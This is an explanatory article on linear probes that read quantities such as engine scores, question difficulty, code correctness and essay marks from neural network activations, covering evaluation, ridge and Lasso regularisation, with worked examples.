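# Linear probes: reading scores and other quantities from neural network activations, and what regularisation changes

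## What a linear probe is and what it is asked to read

A linear probe is a linear regression that researchers fit to predict a quantity from a trained neural network's internal activations, such as a chess engine's score for a position, the difficulty of an exam question, the chance that a piece of code will pass its tests, or the mark a human rater would give an essay. The network stays frozen while the probe's weights are fitted. If the probe predicts the quantity well on examples it was not fitted on, the quantity is *linearly decodable* at the point in the network where the activations were taken, meaning that a weighted sum of those activations recovers it at least approximately.

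Alain and Bengio named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a machine without disturbing it.

### From a network to a table of numbers

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. The list a layer outputs for a given input to the network is called the activation vector, or activation, at that layer. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, has 20 layers in its main trunk. Each outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 numbers per position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes at each of those layers.

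To probe a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, a researcher has to choose a token (a word or piece of a word) in the text as well as a layer. The model keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and it is where researchers usually probe. They often choose the last token of the prompt, because in most language models each position receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole prompt.

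Running the network on many inputs and saving one activation vector for each gives a table with *n* rows (examples) and *d* columns (coordinates of the vector). Another column holds the target, the quantity to predict. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses a table with 444 rows, one per programming task, and 2,560 columns, the width of the language model Qwen3-4B. The target is 1 if the model's first attempt at the task passed its unit tests and 0 if it failed. Di Cicco took the activations before the model wrote any code.

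In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of interpretability methods, the probe multiplies each coordinate *h* by a weight *w*, adds the products and adds a constant *b*:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b$$

For a yes-or-no target, researchers usually pass this sum through a function that converts it to a probability, which turns linear regression into logistic regression.

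### Quantities that would otherwise need a grader

A probe's target can be almost any property of an input. Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, probed graph-classification networks for the number of four-sided loops in each graph. *Evaluation-relevant* quantities are a narrower group. They measure how good, hard, correct or preferred something is, and obtaining them normally takes a grader, an engine or repeated runs of the model.

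One quantity a probe may be asked to read is the engine score in the AlphaZero study, which is the total that the conventional chess program Stockfish 8 assigns to a position. Another is question difficulty, which has at least two versions, difficulty for humans and difficulty for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) measures human difficulty from secondary-school students' results on about 4,000 competition problems. It measures model difficulty from how often a language model solved a problem over repeated attempts, with 50 attempts per problem for the smaller models and 5 for the largest. A probe may also be asked to read answer correctness, such as Di Cicco's pass-or-fail label, or human quality ratings. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) uses the marks that raters gave to 75 responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of college students'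 English.

Much of the appeal of probes is that they take little compute. A probe needs one pass over the prompt and one weighted sum, far less than fifty attempts at a mathematics problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to a suitable model from a pool, and on the MATH benchmark they matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. *BoRP* (2026) describes using a probe for human satisfaction to score all conversations with an assistant, with only the uncertain cases going on to a generative grader or a person. These savings begin only after somebody has labelled the examples used to fit the probe.

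McGrath and colleagues probed a chess network that had never seen a human game to find out whether it had come to represent quantities that human players and programmers devised, such as Stockfish's score. Nobody needs a probe to get the score itself, since Stockfish computes it quickly.

### Splitting, standardising, fitting

Researchers split the table's rows into three groups. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as which layer to use, and use the test set only for the final score. The test data are called *held-out*. McGrath and colleagues had plenty of positions and used 100,000 for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation instead. They divide the rows into folds, fit the probe on all but one, score it on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been left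 out once. Huang and colleagues, with 75 responses, left out one response at a time.

A random split can still inflate a probe's test score if rows in the training and test sets resemble each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes many activations from the same chain of written reasoning, and these are strongly correlated. If they were split at random, the probe could score well by recognising chains from its training set. The study therefore splits by question, so that each chain is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. McGrath and colleagues deleted duplicate positions for the same reason.

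The next step is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts all coordinates on the same scale. This matters because most probes penalise large weights (discussed in the sections on ridge regression and the Lasso), and a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect. The mean and standard deviation must be computed from the training rows only, or information about the test set leaks into the fit. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) follows this rule and notes that most earlier studies probed raw activations.

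The researcher then fits a separate probe at each layer, using the same rows and targets, so any difference in score between layers comes from the activations.

### R² and the choice of layer

For a numerical target the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. With true values $y_i$, predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and mean $\bar{y}$ over the test set,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

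Suppose five held-out essays have human marks from 1 to 5, so that the mean is 3.

| Essay | Human mark | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance of mark from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 3 | 10 |

R² is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Perfect predictions would give 1, and predicting 3 for every essay would give 0. A probe that ranked the essays correctly but scored each one two points too high would have squared errors summing to 20 and an R² of −1. Negative values are common in practice because a probe can fit chance patterns in its training rows that don't hold in new ones.

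Yes-or-no targets need a different measure, often the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5.

When each layer has its own probe, reporting only the best test score tends to overstate performance, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Di Cicco avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training portion of each split, refitting the probe on that portion, and scoring it once on the held-out fifth of the tasks. Over 50 random splits the mean AUC was 0.881, against 0.657 for a predictor given only the length of the prompt. The chosen layer varied between splits (layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13) because the eight layers tried differed by no more than 0.005 in cross-validated AUC. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used cross-validation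 to choose the layer, the penalty and the token position, and *LUMOS* (2026), which probes for whether an answer is correct, chooses the layer on a separate development set.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve layers per model and found that the shortcut inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, averaged within each task. This inflation is small, but it could be larger when examples are scarce. Huang and colleagues report the highest score among 16 to 42 layers, for one task with only 21 responses, so their peak values are probably somewhat too high. To check whether the peaks could be due to chance, they shuffled the marks 1,000 times, refitted the probes, and corrected for the number of layers. The peak passed this test in all 25 of their language models for full essays, but in only 9 of 25 for short answers.

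Most probing studies aim to show how a probe's score changes with depth. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. The pattern is less regular in language models. In the essay-scoring study, the mean peak R² was 0.43 for short answers, 0.63 for emails and 0.77 for essays, and R² usually fell after the peak. The last layer typically kept about two-thirds of the peak, and its R² was below zero in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, so probing only that layer would miss a good deal. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) plots 617 such curves and finds peaks in early, middle and late layers.

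*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that the layer where a probe scores best is where it recovers a concept most easily, which may not be where the network stores that concept.

### Why the probe stays linear

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can often fit the data better, but its success is harder to interpret. Given enough chess positions and their engine scores, a large enough network could learn to evaluate chess from the board alone, so we could learn nothing about AlphaZero from its success as a probe. More generally, Barez and colleagues write that when a complex probe scores well, either the activations encode the property or the probe has computed it from other features. They advise preferring simple probes.

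Keeping a probe linear can also help limit overfitting. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared linear probes with neural networks of one and two hidden layers, using 600 training examples per domain. The neural networks gave worse-calibrated predictions in every domain, mostly because they overfitted.

A probe can overfit even if it is linear. Di Cicco's table has far more columns than rows, so a linear function can usually match any set of training targets exactly, including random ones. Testing on held-out data reveals this overfitting, and penalising the weights limits it.

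A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear and neural network probes on the language model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, and which did better depended on the target. When the target was the share of attempts that succeeded, the linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true values, compared with 0.11 for the neural network probe. When the target was whether a majority vote over five attempts was correct, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.64 and the neural network probe 0.76. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't establish that the information is missing, because it may be encoded nonlinearly.

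### Accessible information

It may seem odd that deeper layers can score better at all. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, rules out any gain in information along the way. If *Y* is the target, *X* the input and *H* the activation computed from it, then

$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The network's weights do not get round this. They are fixed, and count as part of the processing. So no layer of ResNet-50 contains more information about what is in a photograph than the pixels do, even though the probe's error drops by two-thirds on the way up.

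Processing information changes how easy it is to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to run. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with encrypted messages. An observer with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the encrypted message as from the plain text, but for any real reader, decryption creates usable information.

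Their theory defines usable information relative to a fixed set of allowed predictors, and R² turns out to be a special case. Let the observer predict *Y* only by naming a bell curve of variance ½, centred on a linear function of the activation. The loss, the negative logarithm of the density at the true value, then equals the squared error plus a constant. Without the activation, the best centre is the mean of *Y*, and the expected loss is Var(*Y*) plus the constant. With it, the expected loss is the smallest achievable mean squared error plus the same constant. The difference is the usable information:

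$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{MSE}_{\min} = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

A probe's R² therefore measures how accessible a quantity is to a linear readout, and *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) interprets its probes this way. Whether the information is present at all is a separate and often trivial question. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that the representations of the language model BERT provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence. A quantity can also become more accessible without any training. Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error fall from 8% to 2% in a digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights. Later work therefore compares a probe with baselines such as untrained networks, raw inputs and random labels.

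There is less agreement on why a weighted sum can recover so much. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) attribute it to the design of transformers. Attention copies information between tokens through a matrix multiplication, and the last step uses another to turn the residual stream into scores for the next token. They argue that a property passing through such a linear step must lie in the same directions of activation space in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In the runs where an orderly circular structure formed anyway, the linear probe also succeeded.

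The experiment supports the idea that linear outputs push activations towards linear form. However, the theorem starts from properties that a linear step already decodes, so it does not show whether essay quality or question difficulty is one of them. Saurez and colleagues also exclude properties that act through nonlinear gating, such as attention's selection of tokens. The argument does not apply to AlphaZero, which is a convolutional network.

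## Ordinary least squares and ridge regression

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is the simplest way to fit a probe. It picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors on the training rows as small as possible. Let $H$ be the table of activations, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and let $y$ be the column of targets. Subtracting the training mean from every column removes the need for the constant $b$, which leaves

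$$\min_w \; \lVert y - Hw \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is a sum of squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in closed form:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{OLS}} = (H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top y$$

The vector $H^\top y$ measures how each coordinate varies with the target. The matrix $H^\top H$ measures how the coordinates vary with one another, and its inverse corrects for the overlap, so that a signal shared by two coordinates isn't counted twice. The inverse doesn't exist if some column of $H$ is a weighted sum of the others. After centring, this always happens when $H$ has at least as many columns as rows.

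### Perfect fits to any target

Suppose there are two essays and two coordinates, and ignore the constant. The first essay has activations (1, 2) and a mark of 4, and the second has activations (2, 1) and a mark of 5. The probe has to satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 4$ and $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, and the weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$ do so exactly. If somebody swapped the marks, the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$ would fit just as well.

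The same thing happens at any size. With $n$ examples there are $n$ equations, and $n$ or more weights can solve them for any targets, even shuffled marks or dice rolls, as long as no example's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others'. The training R² is then 1 because there are enough weights, so it is not evidence about the network. A probe fitted to Di Cicco's table of coding tasks has many more weights than examples.

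When columns outnumber rows, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and a common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its held-out error is worst when there are about as many columns as rows. In *Ridge Regularization*, Hastie (2020) simulated 100 noisy examples and fitted models with more and more coordinates. Test error rose sharply as the number of coordinates approached 100, because the fit had to fluctuate widely to pass through every point. Error fell beyond 100, where smaller weights could fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty had a fairly flat error curve throughout.

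OLS can also overfit badly when rows outnumber columns. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed one layer of the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people, with the target scaled to variance 1. They fitted OLS to 80% of the names, which gives $n = 6{,}400$ rows and $d = 4{,}096$ columns. The mean squared error was 0.05 on the training names and 0.38 on the held-out names, so R² fell from about 0.95 to about 0.62. In standard theory for Gaussian data, the ratio of held-out to training error is roughly $1/(1 - d/n)^2$, which is 7.7 here. The measured ratio is about 7.6, so ordinary overfitting can account for the whole gap. A ridge probe on the same split had a training error of 0.27 and a held-out error of 0.28.

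### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, adds the sum of squared weights to the objective, multiplied by a penalty strength λ:

$$\min_w \; \lVert y - Hw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \hat{w}_\lambda = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so ridge adds λ to each diagonal entry of $H^\top H$. The inverse then exists for any positive λ, however many columns $H$ has. Ridge normally does not penalise the constant $b$.

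In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted ridge probes at every layer of the Llama-2 models to predict where places are and when events happened. For nearly 40,000 places around the world, a probe on the layer 60% of the way through the largest model reached a held-out R² of 0.91.

The penalty pulls all the weights towards zero, so ridge estimates are biased. They also vary less from one sample to the next, which can more than make up for the bias when data are scarce or noisy. In Hastie's Bayesian reading, if the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the best λ is the variance of the noise in the target divided by the variance of the weights. A target with noisy labels, such as a single rater's essay marks, therefore calls for a larger λ than an exact one, other things being equal.

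### The weight along one principal component

The penalty's effect on the probe's direction is easier to see if we use the principal components of the layer's activations as axes. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, from most to least. The activations' coordinates along different components are uncorrelated over the data.

Emneby and colleagues use these axes to split the ridge problem into $d$ separate ones. Let $z_j$ be the position of example $j$ along one component, and $y_j$ its centred target. Since the components are uncorrelated, the squared error has no terms that mix their weights. The sum of squared weights is also the same in the new axes as in the old. The weight $w$ on this component therefore minimises

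$$\sum_j (w z_j - y_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j y_j$, and dividing by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, y)}{\text{var}(z) + \lambda/n}$$

The covariance measures how much the component and the target vary together. Dividing it by the component's variance gives the slope, which is the change in the target per unit of the component. Ridge adds λ/n to this variance, which keeps the divisor from getting close to zero. A component keeps almost all its OLS weight if its variance is far above λ/n, half if its variance equals λ/n, and almost none if its variance is far below λ/n.

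With λ = 0, the formula gives the OLS weight. When λ/n is much larger than every variance, each weight is close to $n \cdot \text{cov}(z, y)/\lambda$. As λ grows further, the weights shrink towards zero but their ratios approach the ratios of the covariances, so the probe points in the direction of covariance with the target. This isn't the direction of greatest variance, since a high-variance component that has no covariance with the target gets no weight. In Llama-2-7B, one ridge probe pointed in a direction with variance 3.83, while the top principal component had variance 25,570.

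OLS can give large weights to components that vary little, even when they are unrelated to the target. In a finite sample, the covariance between an unrelated component and the target is rarely zero. Its typical size is $\sigma_z \sigma_y / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. OLS divides this covariance by $\sigma_z^2$, which gives a weight of about $\sigma_y / (\sigma_z \sqrt{n})$. This weight grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ approaches zero. With ridge, the divisor is never below $\lambda/n$, so the weight approaches zero instead. Unrelated components are probably common. In the birth-year study, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with the target within three standard errors of zero.

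### A worked example with two components

Suppose a probe has 1,000 training examples and a target with variance 1. Component A has variance 4 and covariance 1.6 with the target. Component B has variance 0.0001 and is unrelated to the target, but sampling noise gives it a covariance of about $0.01 \times 1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.00032$.

The OLS weights are 1.6/4 = 0.4 for A and 0.00032/0.0001 ≈ 3.2 for B, so the probe points about 83° away from A. Yet A alone gives an R² of $1.6^2/4 = 0.64$, and B adds only 0.001 on the training data. B's weight is pure noise, so on new data it lowers R² by about 0.001.

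Setting λ = 10 makes λ/n = 0.01, which raises the divisor for A from 4 to 4.01 and the divisor for B from 0.0001 to 0.0101. The weights become 0.40 and 0.03, and the angle falls to about 4.5°. The table also includes two stronger penalties.

| λ/n | Weight on A | Weight on B | Angle from A | Expected held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 0.400 | 3.2 | 83° | 0.639 |
| 0.01 | 0.399 | 0.03 | 4.5° | 0.640 |
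| 1 | 0.320 | 0.0003 | 0.06° | 0.614 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.000003 | 0.01° | 0.048 |

The directions in the first two rows differ by 78°, while held-out R² differs by 0.001. Either probe would work for prediction, but they would lead to very different conclusions about which direction is associated with the target. The probe in the last row points almost exactly along A, but its weights are so small that it predicts nearly the same value for every example.

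B adds very little to the error because it is a single component, but hundreds of such components together can add a lot, as in the birth-year probe.

Ridge shrinks the weight on a low-variance component whether the component is noise or carries information. If B had a real covariance of 0.005 with the target, OLS would give it a weight of 50 and gain another 0.25 of R². With λ/n = 0.01, the weight would be about 0.5, and nearly all of that gain would disappear. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that low-variance directions don't matter much. Testing whether the network itself relies on them requires interventions, which a later section covers.

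*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) makes the opposite choice, using OLS to find a direction for changing molecules. It probes a model of molecules for chemical properties and uses the probe's weights as the direction. Because the ridge penalty alters the weights, the study uses ridge only to check how well each property can be predicted. Both methods predicted several properties well. Based on the formula, using OLS for the direction seems reasonable if the data are plentiful and no component has much lower variance than the rest. Otherwise, the direction may mostly reflect noise.

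### Choosing λ

Training error can't be used to choose λ, because it is always lowest at λ = 0. The usual method is to fit the probe at a range of λ values, often spaced by a constant factor, and keep the value that gives the lowest prediction error on a validation set or in cross-validation.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sounds expensive, since it calls for $n$ separate fits at each λ. For ridge a single fit is enough. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the ordinary prediction for example $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(-i)}$ the prediction from a probe fitted without that example. Then, as Hastie shows,

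$$y_i - \hat{y}_i^{(-i)} = \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{1 - R_{ii}}, \qquad R = H(H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top$$

The number $R_{ii}$ measures how much an example's own target affects its prediction. If it is 0.9, a training error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1 when the example is left out of the fit. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ with this shortcut. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a closely related method, and extends the upper end of the search from 1,000 to 100,000 for transformer activations. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves, for large samples and under its assumptions, that choosing λ by leave-one-out error gives predictions as good as those from the best possible λ.

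Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't help if near-duplicates of the held-out row stay in the training data. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which probes language models for how a piece of evidence bears on causal questions, keeps all the examples from one scenario in the same fold, but only as a check. Its main results use a penalty of 100, fixed in advance for every model and condition, so that better tuning of one side couldn't explain a difference.

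The penalty can also be chosen without held-out data. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) choose the penalty that maximises the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights the penalty makes plausible. Their linear probes for German parts of speech overfitted when the penalty was weak, with a widening gap between training and test loss. When they gave each weight its own penalty, the best probes for English effectively set a whole group of weights to zero.

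All these methods evaluate λ by how well the probe predicts. As the worked example shows, very different directions may predict about equally well, so prediction can be a weak guide to the direction. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions when the direction matters.

### Standardisation and layers

On raw activations, the ridge penalty falls hardest on coordinates that vary little, since they need large weights. Standardising first removes this difference. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the ridge weight in the original units is then

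$$w_j = \frac{n}{n + \lambda} \, w_j^{\text{OLS}}$$

which follows from the formulas that Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give for ridge. All the weights shrink by the same factor, whatever the coordinate's original variance.

Suppose A and B in the worked example were two coordinates of the activation vector, and the researcher standardised them first. Ridge would then shrink both weights equally, and after conversion to the original units the probe would still point 83° away from A, at any λ. In a real layer the coordinates are correlated, and some combinations of them still vary little after standardising, so ridge suppresses those. These directions differ from the ones it would suppress in the raw activations. Larsson and Wallin conclude that normalisation is part of the model and not just a preparatory step.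 A reported λ means little unless readers also know how the activations were scaled and whether the objective sums or averages the errors.

The best λ can differ between layers because the amount of shrinkage depends on the size of λ/n relative to the variances of the activations, which change with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the length of the residual stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer, so variances grow by roughly 9%. A fixed λ on raw activations is therefore a weaker penalty in later layers. Standardising removes this growth, but layers also differ in how correlated their coordinates are and in how much of the target can be linearly decoded from them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) tries 20 penalties between 100 and 100 million separately for each candidate layer and each target, then repeats the search after choosing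 a layer.

The penalty's effect on scores varies. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) refitted its yes-or-no and multi-class probes at five penalties covering a 10,000-fold range. In one model, TabPFNv2, accuracy jumped by about 0.3 between layers 8 and 9 at every penalty. A jump that large doesn't depend on careful tuning, though a difference of one or two percentage points between layers might.

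### Yes-or-no targets

Logistic regression converts the weighted sum $s = w \cdot h + b$ to the probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The loss for one example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is $s$ if the true answer is yes and $-s$ if it is no. A positive margin means the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary.

If some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary, multiplying the weights and the constant by ten multiplies every margin by ten. For an example with a margin of 1, this reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005. Scaling up further always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Adding an L2 penalty gives a finite solution, because the squared weights eventually grow faster than the loss falls. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits probes of this kind to the last token of each sentence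 and tunes the penalty on a development set.

Perfect separation, the yes-or-no counterpart of a perfect OLS fit, is common. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested all 28 layers of a language model on six datasets and found that a linear boundary could separate the training examples in 152 of the 168 layer-dataset pairs.

RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe) tunes the penalty strength λ separately for every model, layer and dataset. It standardises the activations with training statistics, fits a logistic probe at 100 values of λ from strong to weak, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. It then refits on the training and validation rows together. Its objective averages the loss over rows, so it reduces λ in proportion to the added rows to keep the same balance between total loss and penalty. Finally, it divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation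 to get a direction in the network's original activation space.

Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with four other methods on six language models and six datasets of yes-or-no labels, such as sentiment, the truth of statements, hate speech and sarcasm. The first of the four, the fixed-penalty probe, is RAPTOR's logistic regression with an untuned penalty. The mean-difference method subtracts the average activation of the no examples from that of the yes examples. GCS models a concept as a distribution over directions, and xRFM is a nonlinear method. To measure stability, they refitted 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training data, and averaged the absolute cosine between the resulting directions. An average of 1 means that all the directions lie on the same line.

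| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Median stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| Fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |

The comparison with the fixed penalty most directly measures the benefit of tuning, which is about three points at the best layer. The gain varied by dataset. On the hate-speech dataset, tuning raised best-layer accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68.3% to 75.9%, but it made almost no difference on statements about cities, where every method scored above 97%.

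The mean-difference row is consistent with the earlier mathematics. For a yes-or-no target, the difference between the two classes' average activations is proportional to the covariance of the activations with the target, so it points in the direction that ridge approaches at very large λ on raw activations. This method is the most stable of the five because it never divides by a small variance, but it is also the least accurate because it doesn't correct for correlations between coordinates.

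RAPTOR's small lead over xRFM is less certain than its lead over the fixed penalty. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements, RAPTOR led xRFM by 1.94 points with a random split of rows, but by only 0.01 when all statements about one subject stayed on the same side of the split. RAPTOR takes much less compute to fit than xRFM or GCS, but it is slower than the two simplest methods.

Gao and colleagues also wanted directions they could add to a model's activations to change what it writes. In a blind test on neutral film-review prompts, a language model rated the strength of the intended sentiment from 1 to 10. In the 160 of 300 cases where all outputs were valid, the average rating was 2.88 with RAPTOR's directions, 2.14 with those from GCS and 1.74 with no change.

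## Lasso and other sparse probes

Ridge makes weights smaller but almost never exactly zero, so a ridge probe on a layer with 4,096 coordinates uses all 4,096. Lasso, which Tibshirani proposed in 1996, sets many weights to exactly zero and so picks out a subset of the coordinates. It replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of absolute weights, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\min_w \; \lVert y - Hw \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

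McGrath and colleagues used Lasso to predict Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations, as the next section describes. For yes-or-no targets, researchers add Lasso's L1 penalty to the logistic loss.

### Why some weights are exactly zero

Suppose the coordinates are standardised and uncorrelated, and let $c$ be one coordinate's covariance with the target. After dividing by $n$, the part of the objective that depends on this coordinate's weight is

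$$w^2 - 2cw + 2t|w|, \qquad t = \frac{\lambda}{2n}$$

For positive $w$ the derivative is $2w - 2c + 2t$, which is zero at $w = c - t$. This solution is only positive if $c$ is larger than $t$. In the same way, a negative solution $w = c + t$ exists only if $c$ is below $-t$. Between those limits, moving the weight away from zero in either direction adds more penalty than it removes error, so the weight stays at zero. The three cases combine into a rule called soft thresholding:

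$$w = \text{sign}(c)\,\max(|c| - t,\, 0)$$

Ridge gives $w = c/(1 + \lambda/n)$ for the same coordinate, which is zero only if $c$ is. The results differ because the two penalties grow at different rates near zero. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum of absolute values but only 0.0001 to the sum of squares, so under ridge even a tiny covariance is enough to justify the increase.

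Take three coordinates with covariances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, a Lasso threshold *t* of 0.1, and a ridge penalty λ/n of 0.1.

| Covariance with target | OLS weight | Lasso weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Lasso subtracts the same amount from every weight, while ridge divides every weight by the same factor. If the target has variance 1 and these covariances are exact, OLS has an R² of 0.4525 and Lasso has 0.43. Dropping the third coordinate accounts for little of that loss, since OLS on the other two would reach 0.45. The rest comes from shrinking the weights that Lasso kept. Many researchers therefore use Lasso only to choose coordinates, then refit a probe on those coordinates with a weaker or different penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* refits with an L2 penalty.

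The threshold also filters out most of the noise. With 400 examples, the covariance of an unrelated coordinate has a standard error of about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 removes roughly 95% of unrelated coordinates. In a layer with 10,000 of them, about 450 would still get through.

### The case for calling a sparse probe interpretable

People often call sparse probes interpretable because a person can inspect ten weights but not four thousand. Those ten weights show where a network holds a quantity only if a few coordinates are enough to predict it, each coordinate means something on its own, and the probe selects the same coordinates when fitted to new data. A short list is no more informative than a long one if its coordinates mean nothing individually, and a selection that changes with every sample mostly reflects the sample rather than the network.

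There is good evidence that a few coordinates are enough for prediction. In the grammaticality study, Lasso selected from the residual stream of all layers at once, and about ten coordinates, or 0.01% of the total, could still separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. Random sets of the same size also did better than chance, but they fell further behind Lasso's selections as the sets got smaller. A short list seems to work partly because the information is spread across so many coordinates.

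Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found the same kind of redundancy. They probed the language model BERT to tell human text from text by six AI generators, using 9,216 coordinates from 12 layers. For each generator, an L1 probe repeatedly selected the same 45 to 62 coordinates. Probes using only those coordinates were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes using all 9,216. Replacing the selected coordinates with average values in the full probes' input reduced accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth. Either the selected coordinates or the thousands that Lasso left out are therefore nearly sufficient on their own.

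### Two neurons with the same signal

Lasso's choice of coordinates is unreliable when neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons have identical standardised activations, each with a covariance of 0.6 with the target. The predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights, and Lasso with a threshold of 0.1 sets this sum to 0.5. Weights of (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) have the same penalty, so they are equally good solutions, and the fitting software determines which one is returned. Ridge has a single solution with equal weights, because these give the smallest sum of squares for any given sum. With λ/n = 0.1, each weight is about 0.29.

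Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn about the same problem in brain scans. When two small volumes of brain tissue carry the same signal, Lasso may arbitrarily keep one and give the other a weight of zero.

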